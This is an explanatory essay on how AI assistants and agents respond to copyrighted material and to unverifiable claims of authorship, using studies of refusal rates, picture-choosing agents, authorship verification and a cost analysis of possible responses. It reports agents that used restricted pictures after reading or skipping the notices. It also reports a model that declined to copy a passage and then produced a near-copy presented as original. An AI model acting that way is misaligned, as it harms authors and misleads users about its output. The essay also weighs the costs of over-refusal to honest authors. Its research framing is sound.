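*Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how six models responded when a user supplied copyrighted text. The models are all very old now, but the experiment is still useful because it compared requests to repeat the text with requests to paraphrase it.

The researchers took passages of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation. They presented each passage with its original copyright notice, a plain "All Rights Reserved" notice, or no notice. Three experienced ChatGPT users wrote requests to repeat the passage, extract part of it, paraphrase it or translate it, and a GPT model then reworded those requests. This produced 43,200 queries.

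GPT-4 judged whether each answer was a refusal on copyright or ethical grounds. People checked 200 of these judgements and agreed with 98% of them.

A model may refuse one phrasing of a request and accept another, so the researchers gave more weight to the phrasings that a language model was more likely to produce. Suppose that f is 1 when the model refuses a phrasing and 0 when it complies, and p is the probability of that phrasing. The refusal rate across n phrasings is then:

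refusal rate = (p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

If three phrasings had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model that refused only the last would have a refusal rate of 20%, not one in three.

The table gives the refusal rates that Xu and colleagues found.

| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.33% | 4.67% | 0.00% | 19.05% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 22.22% | 12.04% | 13.89% | 3.85% |
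| LLaMA-3 8B | 11.11% | 3.70% | 1.85% | 0.93% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.63% | 0.00% | 0.93% | 4.67% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92% | 0.00% | 2.78% | 2.08% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.00% | 2.90% | 2.94% | 0.00% |

GPT-4 Turbo refused more than half of the requests to repeat a passage and none of the requests to paraphrase one. To prevent false authorship claims, it should refuse paraphrasing more often than repetition, since repeating a passage gives the user only what they already had. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models less often on paraphrasing and translation than on direct repetition.

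By OpenAI's later rule, though, GPT-4 Turbo was right to paraphrase, and many of its refusals to repeat text look like mistakes.

The copyright notice made little difference overall, and five of the six models behaved almost identically with every kind. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced less of the source when the passage carried "All Rights Reserved", and slightly less again with the original notice. The researchers counted shared wording, so their results are a poor guide to whether a notice would make a model more cautious about paraphrasing.

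They also tried adding the word "copyrighted" to the request and a warning not to follow instructions if the text was under copyright. GPT-4 Turbo then copied less, especially when they repeated the warning ten times, but it did not stop copying. Because the warning told the model to refuse, the change shows that it partly followed an instruction, not that it had started to consider authors' interests.

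In one exchange in the study, a user asked the model to repeat a passage word for word. The model replied that it could not because the text might be copyrighted, but that it could write "an original story" instead. The story it wrote scored above 0.8 out of 1 for overlap with the source.

Nobody in the study claimed to have written a passage, so it cannot show whether "I wrote this" would have changed the results. Refusing was also not always right, since people translate news articles to understand them and paraphrase chapters to study for exams. Xu and colleagues counted all four tasks as potentially infringing and said they did not intend a strict legal analysis. A model that refused every paraphrase request would have earned a perfect score on that task, but it would have been almost useless to an honest author who wanted a second draft.

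### Agents choosing pictures from a client's folder

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked agents built on 11 models to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and presentations to investors. The agents had to decide what to assume about material someone else had supplied, though they did not reword text.

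The collection held 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 copyrighted ones from DepositPhotos, a commercial photo library. The researchers paired photographs of similar subject and quality and excluded any with a visible watermark. To tell the two kinds apart reliably, an agent had to read the copyright notice in the file information. Every task had at least one suitable photograph that the agent could lawfully use.

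The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent chose a restricted picture. Each model did each task 240 times under each of four instructions. One was neutral, one reminded the agent to respect intellectual property, one said the job was urgent, and one said it was urgent and told the agent not to worry about licences. In the same study, 176 people without legal training did equivalent tasks.

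The table shows the violation rates for people and six of the models when choosing a picture for a website.

| Who chose | Neutral | Reminder | Urgent | "Don't worry about licenses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6% | 10.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 16.7% | 46.7% | 35.8% |
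| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.0% | 18.3% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |

Half of the pictures were restricted, so an agent choosing at random would have a violation rate of about 50%. With the neutral instruction, Llama-4-Scout did no better than that. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model, was only about 11 percentage points better, and people did about as well as Claude.

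A reminder improved everyone's choices. The agents were clearly capable of checking the notices, but often did not bother until someone raised the subject.

When told not to worry about licences, people and the open-weight models, which anyone can download, chose restricted pictures more often than under the neutral instruction, while all seven proprietary models chose them less often. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make the proprietary models more careful.

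"I wrote this" could have the opposite effect on an assistant, because the user has already said who wrote the text and there is no word like "licence" to prompt a check. Neither study tested this.

The researchers also examined 100 cases in which GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus or Qwen-3VL had chosen a restricted picture:

- In about 45% of cases, the agent never opened the file information.
- In about 25%, it read the copyright notice and then set it aside. Some agents reasoned that the client must have secured the rights because the picture was in the project folder. Others looked at so many pictures that they lost track of which ones were restricted.
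- In about 10%, the agent recognised the risk but put the user's instructions first.
- The remaining 20% were a mixture of other errors, such as reasoning about a picture that did not exist.

Hui and colleagues call the assumption about the project folder "contextual entitlement" and treat it as a mistake, but it is very close to what OpenAI tells its models to assume about pasted text. DepositPhotos sells licences, so a designer who found its pictures in a client's folder might reasonably suppose that the client had paid for them. The benchmark counts using the pictures as a violation because the agent had no sign of a licence, but in a real office some of those uses would be lawful.

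Many models chose restricted pictures substantially more often when the researchers removed the copyright information, which is unsurprising because the pictures looked alike. A user who leaves Pellerin's byline out of the pasted text withholds the same kind of evidence from an assistant that would have noticed her name.

### Misreading, values or a blind spot about rewording

GPT-4 Turbo's results are hard to explain as a mistake about who owned the passages. The model received the same passages with the same notices whether the user asked it to repeat or paraphrase them, so such a mistake should have affected both tasks. Instead, it refused 53.33% of requests for one task and none for the other.

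Complete indifference to authors does not explain the difference either, because an indifferent model would have had no reason to refuse so many requests to repeat text. The results fit a model that treats copying an author's words as taking them but considers rewording acceptable, which falls between misreading and value error.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid reciting copyrighted text, and a request to repeat a page looks much like a request to recite one. A model trained this way might refuse certain kinds of request without connecting them to authors. It would produce the same figures, and it would miss the harm in a rewrite because its training didn't cover it. Complying with the paraphrase requests may also have been right, since none of the users claimed authorship.

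Results from the other models only weakly support a blind spot. Four of the six, including GPT-4 Turbo, refused repetition more often than paraphrasing, but Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B refused paraphrasing slightly more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused to write Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarised proposals, which is evidence against a blind spot that all models share.

Most of the failures in Copyright-Bench happened earlier in the process. An agent that never opens the file information has missed a fact it could easily have checked, which is closer to misreading than to deciding that the photographer's interests are unimportant. Cases where the agent recognised the risk and went ahead are the closest to a value error, but they made up only about a tenth of the failures examined. Even those agents may have given too much weight to the user's wishes rather than none to the photographer's interests.

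The two studies therefore point to different problems. Xu and colleagues varied the task and the copyright notice but did not test a user's claim to have written the text. Hui and colleagues varied what the user said about licences, without ever asking for a rewording. To find out how an assistant responds to a false authorship claim, researchers would have to vary both the claim and the task while keeping the text the same.

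Researchers would also need to tell whether an assistant understood the request or reacted to certain words. Suppose an assistant rewords Pellerin's post after "I wrote this" but refuses after "Joan Pellerin wrote this, and I want to publish it as mine". It may have understood that the credit belongs to her, or it may have become cautious because the message named someone else. They could check by adding a message that names her innocently, such as "Joan Pellerin, who runs our tool library, asked me to rework her post for our newsletter, under her name". An assistant that refused this too would be reacting to the name. The test would also need plenty of real authors making true claims, because an assistant could reject every false claim simply by refusing everyone.

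## Signals that the user may not be the author

Unlike a researcher testing it with false authorship claims, an assistant in ordinary use doesn't know which claims are false. It has only clues from the user's message, the pasted text, the rest of the conversation, and sometimes a search tool or a record of earlier requests. A clue is useful if it appears more often with false claims than with true ones, but honest authors also produce all the clues below, some of them very often.

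### What the user wants the new version to do

Many users who ask for a rewrite want the text to be clearer, cut to 300 words, or suitable for twelve-year-olds, and an editor could judge the result without seeing the source. Other users want the new version to read differently from the source or get past a plagiarism checker, and an editor would have to compare the two texts to judge the result. People with nothing to hide usually have less reason to care how much the two texts differ.

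Some users say openly that they want to hide their source. In *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched 650,000 public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found two news outlets whose staff used the models to write articles. The staff pasted in 182 pieces of source material, 33 of them articles from other news organisations. One user asked for a new article based on one of these and added "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them", though the same user wanted the other outlet credited for very sensitive information. The word "them" also shows that the user did not write the original article. The study can't show how many other users had the same aim but didn't say so.

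A request to make a text differ from its source is better evidence of the user's purpose than of who wrote the text. Pellerin makes the same request when a trade magazine wants something its readers can't already find on her blog. So does a student when a plagiarism checker matches their essay to their own earlier draft. Asking to pass a plagiarism check is more suspicious than asking for a text that reads differently, but honest students also ask for this when they are nervous. A user can also easily avoid giving the signal by asking for "a fresher, clearer version", which will produce much the same rewrite.

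In the running example, the user wants the post to read "differently from the original", which is slight evidence that they didn't write it. An author might be more likely to write "my original", but many would also write "the original".

### Traces of the page the text came from

The pasted text may include signs of its source, such as a byline, a copyright line, a web address or a DOI (the permanent identifier of a published paper). People who copy a whole web page often also copy the text around the article, such as "5 min read", "Share this post" or the titles of related articles.

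If the pasted text includes page elements such as menu links or share buttons, the user copied it from a published page rather than a draft. Authors do this too, because the published page is often the easiest place to find their final version.

A byline is more useful because it gives a name that the assistant can compare with the user's. Pellerin might well leave "By Joan Pellerin" at the top when pasting her own post, so the byline conflicts with the claim only if the assistant has seen a different name for the user, such as "Dave" at the end of an earlier message or the name on the account. Some products give a model that account information. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code quoting the account holder's email address when it was working out who had written one of that person's texts.

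Even a clear conflict can have an innocent explanation. The user may write under a pen name, have changed their surname, or be typing for a colleague. A ghostwriter may have written an article that carries a client's name. Other users are not the author but are free to reword the text. Brigham and colleagues counted 34 press releases among the outlets' source material, and organisations send those out for reporters to use.

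Deleting the byline does not always remove the author's name, because academics often cite their own earlier papers. Desai and colleagues showed models published peer reviews (experts' reports on other people's papers) and asked who had written each one. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer in 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the others.

Xu and colleagues found that copyright notices made little difference to most models. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), which tested models that read images as well as text, found that detailed notices helped but no type of notice worked on every model. Neither study tested a byline that conflicts with the user's name.

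The user in the running example left out Pellerin's byline and web address, so the assistant sees no named author or source. Their absence isn't suspicious, since an author who wants a rewrite has no reason to include her own name.

### Slips about who wrote the text and what it contains

Authors normally call a text "my post" and know what is in it. A user who writes "keep the part where she admits losing the saw" contradicts their claim to have written the post, and one who asks which library it is about nearly does. Details from earlier in the conversation can also conflict with the claim. For example, someone who has just asked for help with a hardware shop's accounts seems unlikely to have run a tool library's phone campaign, though they could have done so as a volunteer.

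If a user claims to be the only author but refers to the author as "she," the slip is hard to explain if the claim is true. "The author" is much weaker evidence against the claim, because academics routinely refer to themselves that way, and someone writing in a second language may have learned it as the polite form.

Honest people also forget what they wrote. A user may have written the post ten years ago, or written only half of a joint article. Another may have had an AI model draft the text and barely read it. Their claim to have written it is doubtful, but they have not taken anything from Pellerin.

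Asking about the post's content is a poor test of authorship, because a plagiarist can look up the answers in it. Asking about something the post leaves out, such as how many volunteers made the calls, is only a little better, because the assistant can't check the answer. With such questions, the assistant will mainly catch users who hesitate or contradict themselves.

The running example contains no slip, because the user has sent only one short message. A second message could contain one, such as a request to change "our library" to "our shop". The real author would be unlikely to ask for that, because it would make the details about the 63 overdue tools and the volunteers false.

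### Differences in style and authorship verification

If a user types in lower case without punctuation and then pastes in 900 polished words, the contrast may suggest that someone else wrote the pasted text. Researchers call the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts authorship verification. A related task, authorship attribution, is to work out who wrote a single text.

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, compared three ways of doing verification:

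- **Counting features.** A program measures more than 4,000 features of style in each text and subtracts one set of numbers from the other. A classifier then decides whether the remaining difference looks like one author or two.
- **Comparing embeddings.** This works like the comparison of meaning used to find reworded text, except that the embeddings mainly reflect style.
- **Training a language model.** The researchers show a model thousands of labelled pairs and train it to answer whether one person wrote both texts.

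They tested these methods on German reviews, forum posts and fan fiction, and on English news articles and tweets. The table gives the best results for the shorter texts. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false matches, and 1 is perfect.

| Texts compared | Language | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews, averaging 184 words | German | 0.89 |
| Two forum posts, averaging 173 words | German | 0.78 |
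| A review and a forum post | German | 0.77 |
| Two tweets | English | 0.90 |
| A news article and a tweet | English | 0.87 |

Half of the German pairs had a single author, so guessing would score about 0.5. At 0.77, the program got nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong. Comparing an article with a tweet is the closest match to comparing a pasted post with a chat message. The 0.87 came from a model trained specifically for verification, whereas an earlier team that only prompted LLaMA-3 70B scored 0.40. An assistant judging style in passing would also lack that training, although current assistants are far more capable than LLaMA-3.

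In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) tested 47 language and embedding models on texts in ten languages. More than half of the texts were no longer than 100 tokens (words or word fragments). The best model had an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning that at the threshold where both kinds of mistake were equally common, it wrongly separated 7.6% of same-author pairs and wrongly matched 7.6% of different-author pairs. At that rate, 76 out of every 1,000 honest authors would look like someone else. The figure for English chats could well be higher, because many of the different-author pairs were probably in two different languages, which makes them easy to tell apart.

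Most requests also contain too little text for authorship verification. Kiefer and colleagues discarded anything under 50 words, and the user's message about Pellerin's post has ten. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that becomes more accurate with more computation, but more computation cannot make up for so short a message.

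#### People who write casually in chat

Few people write to a chatbot the way they write for publication. Yadav and Jiang (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, found that authorship verification improved when they treated each author as having several styles instead of one. Authors were also easier or harder to recognise depending on the size of the audience, the genre and the preceding text.

When Kiefer and colleagues plotted different authors' writing by its measured features, it grouped mainly by genre rather than by author. So someone who types "pls fix this, sounds clunky" above an elegant essay may easily have written both.

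Time and editing make an author's texts less alike. The score for two reviews by the same author fell from 0.90 when they were written within a year of each other to 0.69 when they were written nine to ten years apart. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) notes that editors often revise Reuters articles before publication, which can distort the reporter's style. An AI model that polishes a draft can also distort the writer's style. Desai and colleagues found that models could name the author of only 1% to 4% of the peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated.

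#### People writing in a second language

A second-language writer may type rough English into the chat and paste in an article that a copy editor has corrected. A verification program could attribute the two texts to different people.

The best-known figures on unfairness to these writers come from detectors that look for AI writing rather than false authorship claims. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that, on average, seven early detectors wrongly labelled 61% of 91 essays for the TOEFL English exam as AI-written. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. *Style as a Confound* (2026) links such errors to a narrower vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition, which are also common in AI writing. Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes overall. In tests by Desai and colleagues,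 Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts.

*(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (Wyss and Overdorf, 2025) looked for similar bias in authorship attribution, using English comments by 411 Reddit users. Non-native speakers were no more likely than native speakers to have their comments credited to the wrong person. But when the researchers removed the true author from the list of suspects, the program had to pick someone else, and it tended to choose a person from the true author's demographic group.

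This result is only partly reassuring. Most of the non-native speakers were highly proficient, and the program compared Reddit comments only with other Reddit comments. Second-language writers are most at risk when their rough chat is compared with an edited article, a comparison the program did not make.

Honest authors often fail to match their own published style, so a mismatch is very weak evidence against the user. A match may be stronger evidence in the user's favour. If the user had been chatting for an hour with the same dry humour as Pellerin's post, that would be some reason to believe the claim, but ten words are too few to show such a match.

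### Recognising the text

An assistant may recognise a published text from its training data or find it with a web search. Either way, it could find the author's name, which the user left out.

#### What a model can recognise from training

Models readily recognise famous writing. In *What is Good?* (2026), a model judging the literary quality of 30 passages identified six without being asked, including ones by Toni Morrison and George Orwell, but none of the five news articles. It may have recognised others without mentioning them, but the results suggest that a passage's fame greatly affects whether a model recognises it.

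Models can also identify the author of a text they have never seen. Desai and colleagues gave several models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no search tool or list of candidates. The texts were private or too recent to be in the training data, so the models had to rely on what they knew about the authors. The table shows how often Claude Fable 5.2, the most successful model, was right.

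| Who wrote the text | Authors correctly named |
|---|---|
| Reviewers for *Nature* journals | 78% |
| Reviewers for a machine-learning conference | 55% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum that year | 69% |
| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts in the same forum that year | 13% |
| Fiction writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site | 50% |
| Fiction writers with no Goodreads profile | 4% |

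The model also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 43% of those over 4,000 words but only 14% of those under 500. When its stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so even a low-confidence guess deserves some attention.

Pellerin is probably much closer to the last row of the table than the first. If the assistant didn't recognise her post, that would not be evidence of whether the user wrote it.

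A wrong guess can also name a plausible author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It failed to identify friends of hers who publish little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed two other people in the group, one of them Piper. An assistant might credit Pellerin's post to the head of a better-known tool library, and then doubt Pellerin when she pasted it in.

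Checking directly whether a text was in the training data is harder. Researchers call this membership inference. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that one document leaves only a faint trace in a model trained on an enormous collection. Near-copies make the result even less certain, because a text may overlap heavily with the training data without having been part of it.

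A company could search its training data instead, but Desai and colleagues note that outsiders cannot do this for the leading models. A search for exact matches would also have the same weakness as text matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* reports that OLMoTrace, an exact-match tool, did poorly on longer passages of code with some of the names changed.

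#### What a web search can find

The pasted post is still a verbatim copy, so a web search could lead the assistant to Pellerin's blog. But AI search tools have been bad at tracing excerpts to their sources. In February 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave eight of them 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for the source of each (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time, even though the testers had chosen excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

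Those products are now nearly two years old, and their failure seems to come from how they used search, since Google could find the articles. An assistant may also not search at all, a problem that CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) criticized. The technical obstacles are not large. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles, though a news archive probably would not include Pellerin's blog.

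#### What finding the text does and doesn't show

Finding the post shows that someone published it, and usually when and under what name, but the user may still be that person. The search result would be the same for any author who pasted in their own published article.

In the running example, the user has already mentioned an "original", so the assistant learns little from finding one. Pellerin's name is the useful discovery, about as informative as a byline in the pasted text. The date could matter more if the user had claimed to have written the post last night.

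A search can also find the wrong copy. CJR saw the tools cite versions of articles republished by Yahoo News and, in one case, an unofficial copy. If someone had stolen Pellerin's post and the stolen copy came up first, the search would make her look like the thief. The economist whose stolen paper appeared under other people's names had the same problem with a journal.

### Patterns across many requests

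Anyone, including the user, could have written a single pasted article. But if a user pastes 30 articles with 30 different bylines from the same account and says "I wrote this" each time, nearly all of those claims are probably false. If the claims are spread across separate conversations, an assistant that sees only the current one cannot notice the pattern, but the company that runs it may be able to.

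*WildVis* (2024) describes a tool for browsing large collections of public chat logs. Its developers searched for one of the news outlets that Brigham and colleagues had studied, then selected the scrambled internet address attached to a conversation. This brought up every conversation from that address, including all 15 in the original study.

Companies can also look for patterns across accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group similar conversations. Using it, Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic and, after investigating, concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse. A group of accounts rewording other people's articles for a network of websites might be noticeable in the same way.

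Many honest users would stand out too, because editors, translators and marketing agencies handle other people's articles all day, and an office may share one account. Most of them would not claim to have written everything, though some might type "I wrote this" out of habit or because the assistant had resisted an earlier request. A ghostwriter with 30 clients could truthfully claim to have written every article.

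If Pellerin's post is the first one the user pastes in, there is also no pattern yet, and the company might not notice one until the user has reworded 20 more posts. Noticing it then could protect later authors, but it would be too late to protect Pellerin.

### Strength and cost compared

No study has tested the six groups against each other, so the order in the table is a judgement. The groups are listed from strongest to weakest evidence that the user is not the author, given a clear example of each signal. Cost is ranked from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest).

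| Signal | Why it ranks here | Cost in privacy and delay | Tested in assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns across requests | One person rarely writes under many bylines | 6: links private conversations, and takes many requests to appear | In part: companies and researchers have found other misuse this way |
| Slips in the conversation | A clear slip contradicts the claim | 3: none, unless the assistant asks extra questions | Only proposed |
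| Provenance marks | A byline can conflict with the user's name | 2: little, though the comparison may need the account name | In part: copyright notices tested, conflicting bylines only proposed |
| Recognition or search | Can supply a name, but sometimes the wrong one | 5: a search takes time and may send a private draft to another company | In part: tested for naming authors and finding sources, not for judging a user's claim |
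| Wording of the request | Shows the purpose more than the author | 1: the assistant has to read the request anyway | Only proposed, though it appears in real chats |
| Difference in style | Honest authors often write differently in chat | 4: extra computation, and profiling of the user's writing | Only proposed for chat messages; tested on other texts |

The strongest signal, which comes from linking a user's conversations, is also the most intrusive. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) warns that conversation logs are very hard to anonymise, because unusual wording can identify a person even after names are removed. Linking conversations reveals even more. When the WildVis developers followed the conversations from another internet address, they found someone who appeared to work for an immigration services firm and had shared clients' sensitive information with the chatbot. A company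 that linked conversations to find plagiarists would also come across private information like this.

Trying to identify the user has a similar drawback. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that identified pseudonymous Hacker News users from their profiles and conversations. An assistant could use the same methods to find out whether it was talking to Joan Pellerin, but it would have to investigate every honest user who preferred to stay anonymous. That seems far too intrusive for checking who wrote a blog post about belt sanders.

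The three signals that are easiest to check require little more than reading what the user has sent, so an assistant might as well look for them. They are also the easiest to avoid, and the user in the running example avoids nearly all of them by trimming the pasted text and writing one short message. The only remaining evidence against the claim is that the user wants a version that differs from the original, and Pellerin would ask for the same thing to get her post into the trade magazine.

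## Weighing the signals and choosing a response

Other people besides Pellerin could have an honest reason to send those ten words. A freelancer who has sold an essay to one magazine may want to offer another magazine a version that isn't a reprint. A researcher who has signed over the copyright in a paper may want to respect that contract by explaining the paper in new words on a university website, although a close paraphrase might still need the publisher's permission. Reminding the researcher to check the contract would help more than asking who wrote the paper.

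A ghostwriter can truthfully say "I wrote this" about an article published under a client's name. If the client says it, the claim is false, but the ghostwriter agreed to that and was paid. If one of a paper's four co-authors says it, the claim is partly true, and the other three may not have agreed to a new version.

A person writing in a second language may want their article to stop sounding like a translation, and "make it read differently from the original" is a natural way to ask for this. These writers also have more reason than most to resent a suspicious reply, since early AI-writing detectors wrongly flagged many of their essays.

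### How often people ask for edits to their own text

Editing is one of the main things people do with assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a representative sample of consumer conversations by purpose and found that requests to edit or critique text the user had supplied made up 10.6% of all messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that two-thirds of writing requests involved changing supplied text, including translating it.

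Smaller studies give some idea of what these requests look like. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes a writing experiment in which 100 people with access to an AI tool sent it 357 queries. Of these, 38% were requests for edits, such as condensing or restructuring a passage, 30% were for full drafts, and only 3% were for spelling or grammar checks. The participants were writing stories for the experiment, so presumably few were editing published work.

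None of this shows how many people wrote the text they supplied themselves. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, has a category for messages in which students supply "their own text" to reword, polish or translate. One of its examples reads "reword this: the flaws and inherent nature of humans to turn to war." The student may well have written that phrase, but the message contains no evidence of it. The researchers assumed that the student wrote it, as an assistant has to.

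It is probably a good assumption, but nobody has measured how often it is wrong.

### What two signals add up to

A calculation can still show how the evidence combines. Every input in it is invented.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to reword a published text they say they wrote, and 50 of them are lying. 60% of the liars and 20% of the honest authors want the new version to differ from the source. Among the people who want this, 40% of the liars and 2% of the honest authors have left someone else's byline in the text they pasted.

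| Requests | False claims | Honest claims | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Those that ask for a version unlike the source | 30 | 190 | 13.6% |
| Those that also include another person's byline | 12 | 3.8 | About 76% |

A user who says they want a different version is still much more likely to be honest than not. Liars say this three times as often, but honest authors far outnumber them. Someone else's byline in the pasted text is stronger evidence of a false claim, because honest authors rarely include one.

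The same sum is quicker in odds. The starting odds of a false claim are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Each signal multiplies the odds by its rate among liars divided by its rate among honest authors:

odds after both signals = (1/19) × (60/20) × (40/2) = 60/19

That is 60 false claims for every 19 honest ones, or about 76%.

The user in the running example trimmed the byline, so the last row of the table doesn't apply to them. Of the 220 people who want a different version, 204.2 have no conflicting byline, and 18 of those are lying, so on these numbers the chance that the user's claim is false is about 8.8%.

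#### If the starting rate is wrong

The starting share of false claims matters a great deal, and we know less about it than about any other input. The table varies only this share and keeps the two signals fixed.

| False claims at the start | After the wish for a different version | After the byline as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 37.7% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 75.9% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 93.8% |

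If only one request in 1,000 is dishonest, even a request with a byline that doesn't match the user's name usually comes from an honest person. The rate of dishonest requests probably varies by product. A rewriting tool that advertises that it gets past plagiarism checkers will attract a larger share of them than the editing button in a word processor, so a mismatched byline should count for more in the rewriting tool.

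#### If the signals are connected

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Honest authors who want a different version must be just as likely as other honest authors to paste in someone else's byline, and the same must be true among liars.

Neither assumption is safe, because ghostwriters often have a client's byline on the text and a reason to want a second version. If 10% of the honest authors who want a different version had a conflicting byline, rather than 2%, there would be 19 such authors instead of 3.8, and the chance of a false claim would fall from 76% to about 39%.

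A careful plagiarist asks for different wording and deletes the byline. If only 15% of the liars who want a different version leave the byline in, the 12 false claims become 4.5. With both changes, the chance that the claim is false is about 19%, so an assistant that treated the original 76% as a measurement could be badly wrong about the user.

### One thousand people sending the same message

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask which reply would be best for all of them. Because many people send similar messages, Claude's choice works more like a policy than a single decision.

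Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or worried about safety, the answer is easy to find, and assuming malice would insult them. Claude should be more hesitant if someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas, because that request is more plainly harmful.

The share of users with bad intentions is only one factor. Anthropic says that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to do harm, and that other tasks are fine even if most users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. Rewording a blog post could do far less harm than the tasks Claude should refuse on a one-in-a-million risk.

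Using the invented figures, if 1,000 people sent the running example's message with no byline, about 88 of them would be lying. Rewording the post for everyone would help about 912 honest authors and 88 plagiarists. Refusing everyone would turn away the 912 honest authors, and many of the 88 plagiarists would get the post reworded some other way. If the pasted text had a conflicting byline, about 760 of the 1,000 would be lying, and the assistant could reasonably respond differently.

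The exercise assumes that users don't adapt to the assistant's policy, but they would. If an assistant always questioned conflicting bylines, plagiarists would soon start deleting them, and most of the people who still left one in would be honest. The policy would then mostly bother ghostwriters. It would still have some value with users who don't think of themselves as plagiarists, since they would have no reason to delete the byline.

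### The cost of each mistake

An honest author who is refused loses some time, may miss a deadline, and may feel accused of theft. Pellerin loses credit for her work when an assistant helps someone falsely claim it, and she may never find out. Her loss is usually worse than that of a single refused author, and harder to reverse, because the refused author can at least go to another assistant.

The large number of honest authors is a reason to be cautious about challenging authorship claims. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the 10.6% that ask for edits or criticism come to about 265 million. If an assistant wrongly challenged one in 10,000 of them, that would be about 26,500 honest requests a day.

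These considerations fit into a rough rule. Let c be the cost of a response to an honest user, h the harm a rewrite does to the real author, and s the share of dishonest users whom the response actually stops. The response is worth its cost when the chance of a false claim, p, satisfies:

p > c / (c + h × s)

Suppose refusing an honest author does 1 unit of harm, and rewriting the text for a plagiarist does Pellerin 3 units. If refusing stopped every plagiarist, it would be justified when the probability that the user is a plagiarist is above 25%. If it stopped only one in three, because the others tried again and succeeded, the probability would have to be above 50%. In the running example the probability is 8.8%, so refusing wouldn't be justified in either case.

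A much gentler response can pass the test at 8.8%. If the assistant rewords the post and mentions that editors usually want to know where a piece first appeared, the harm to an honest author is tiny, say 0.01 units. Even if the reminder changes the mind of only one dishonest user in 20, the threshold is about 6%. The weights and probabilities are invented, but the general point doesn't depend on their exact values. Weak evidence can justify a response that would do little harm to an honest author, even when it can't justify a more harmful one.

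### Six possible responses

A determined liar can beat all of these, so the last column of the table assumes that the user tries.

| Response | What an honest author gets | What it does for Pellerin | If the user lies again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword as asked | The version they wanted | Nothing | There is no need to |
| Reword and keep the credit | The same, with a line they may need anyway | Keeps the source visible | The user deletes the line |
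| Ask one question about the use or the byline | The version they wanted, slightly later | Helps if the user answers truthfully | "It's mine" gets the rewrite |
| Offer a credited summary or help with new work | Not quite what they asked for | May send her some readers | The user rejects the offer and starts a new chat |
| Decline only the concealment | A light edit | Leaves most of her sentences searchable | The user asks for "a fresher, clearer version" |
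| Decline altogether | No help, and perhaps an insult | Protects her until the next attempt | The user starts a new chat without the clue |

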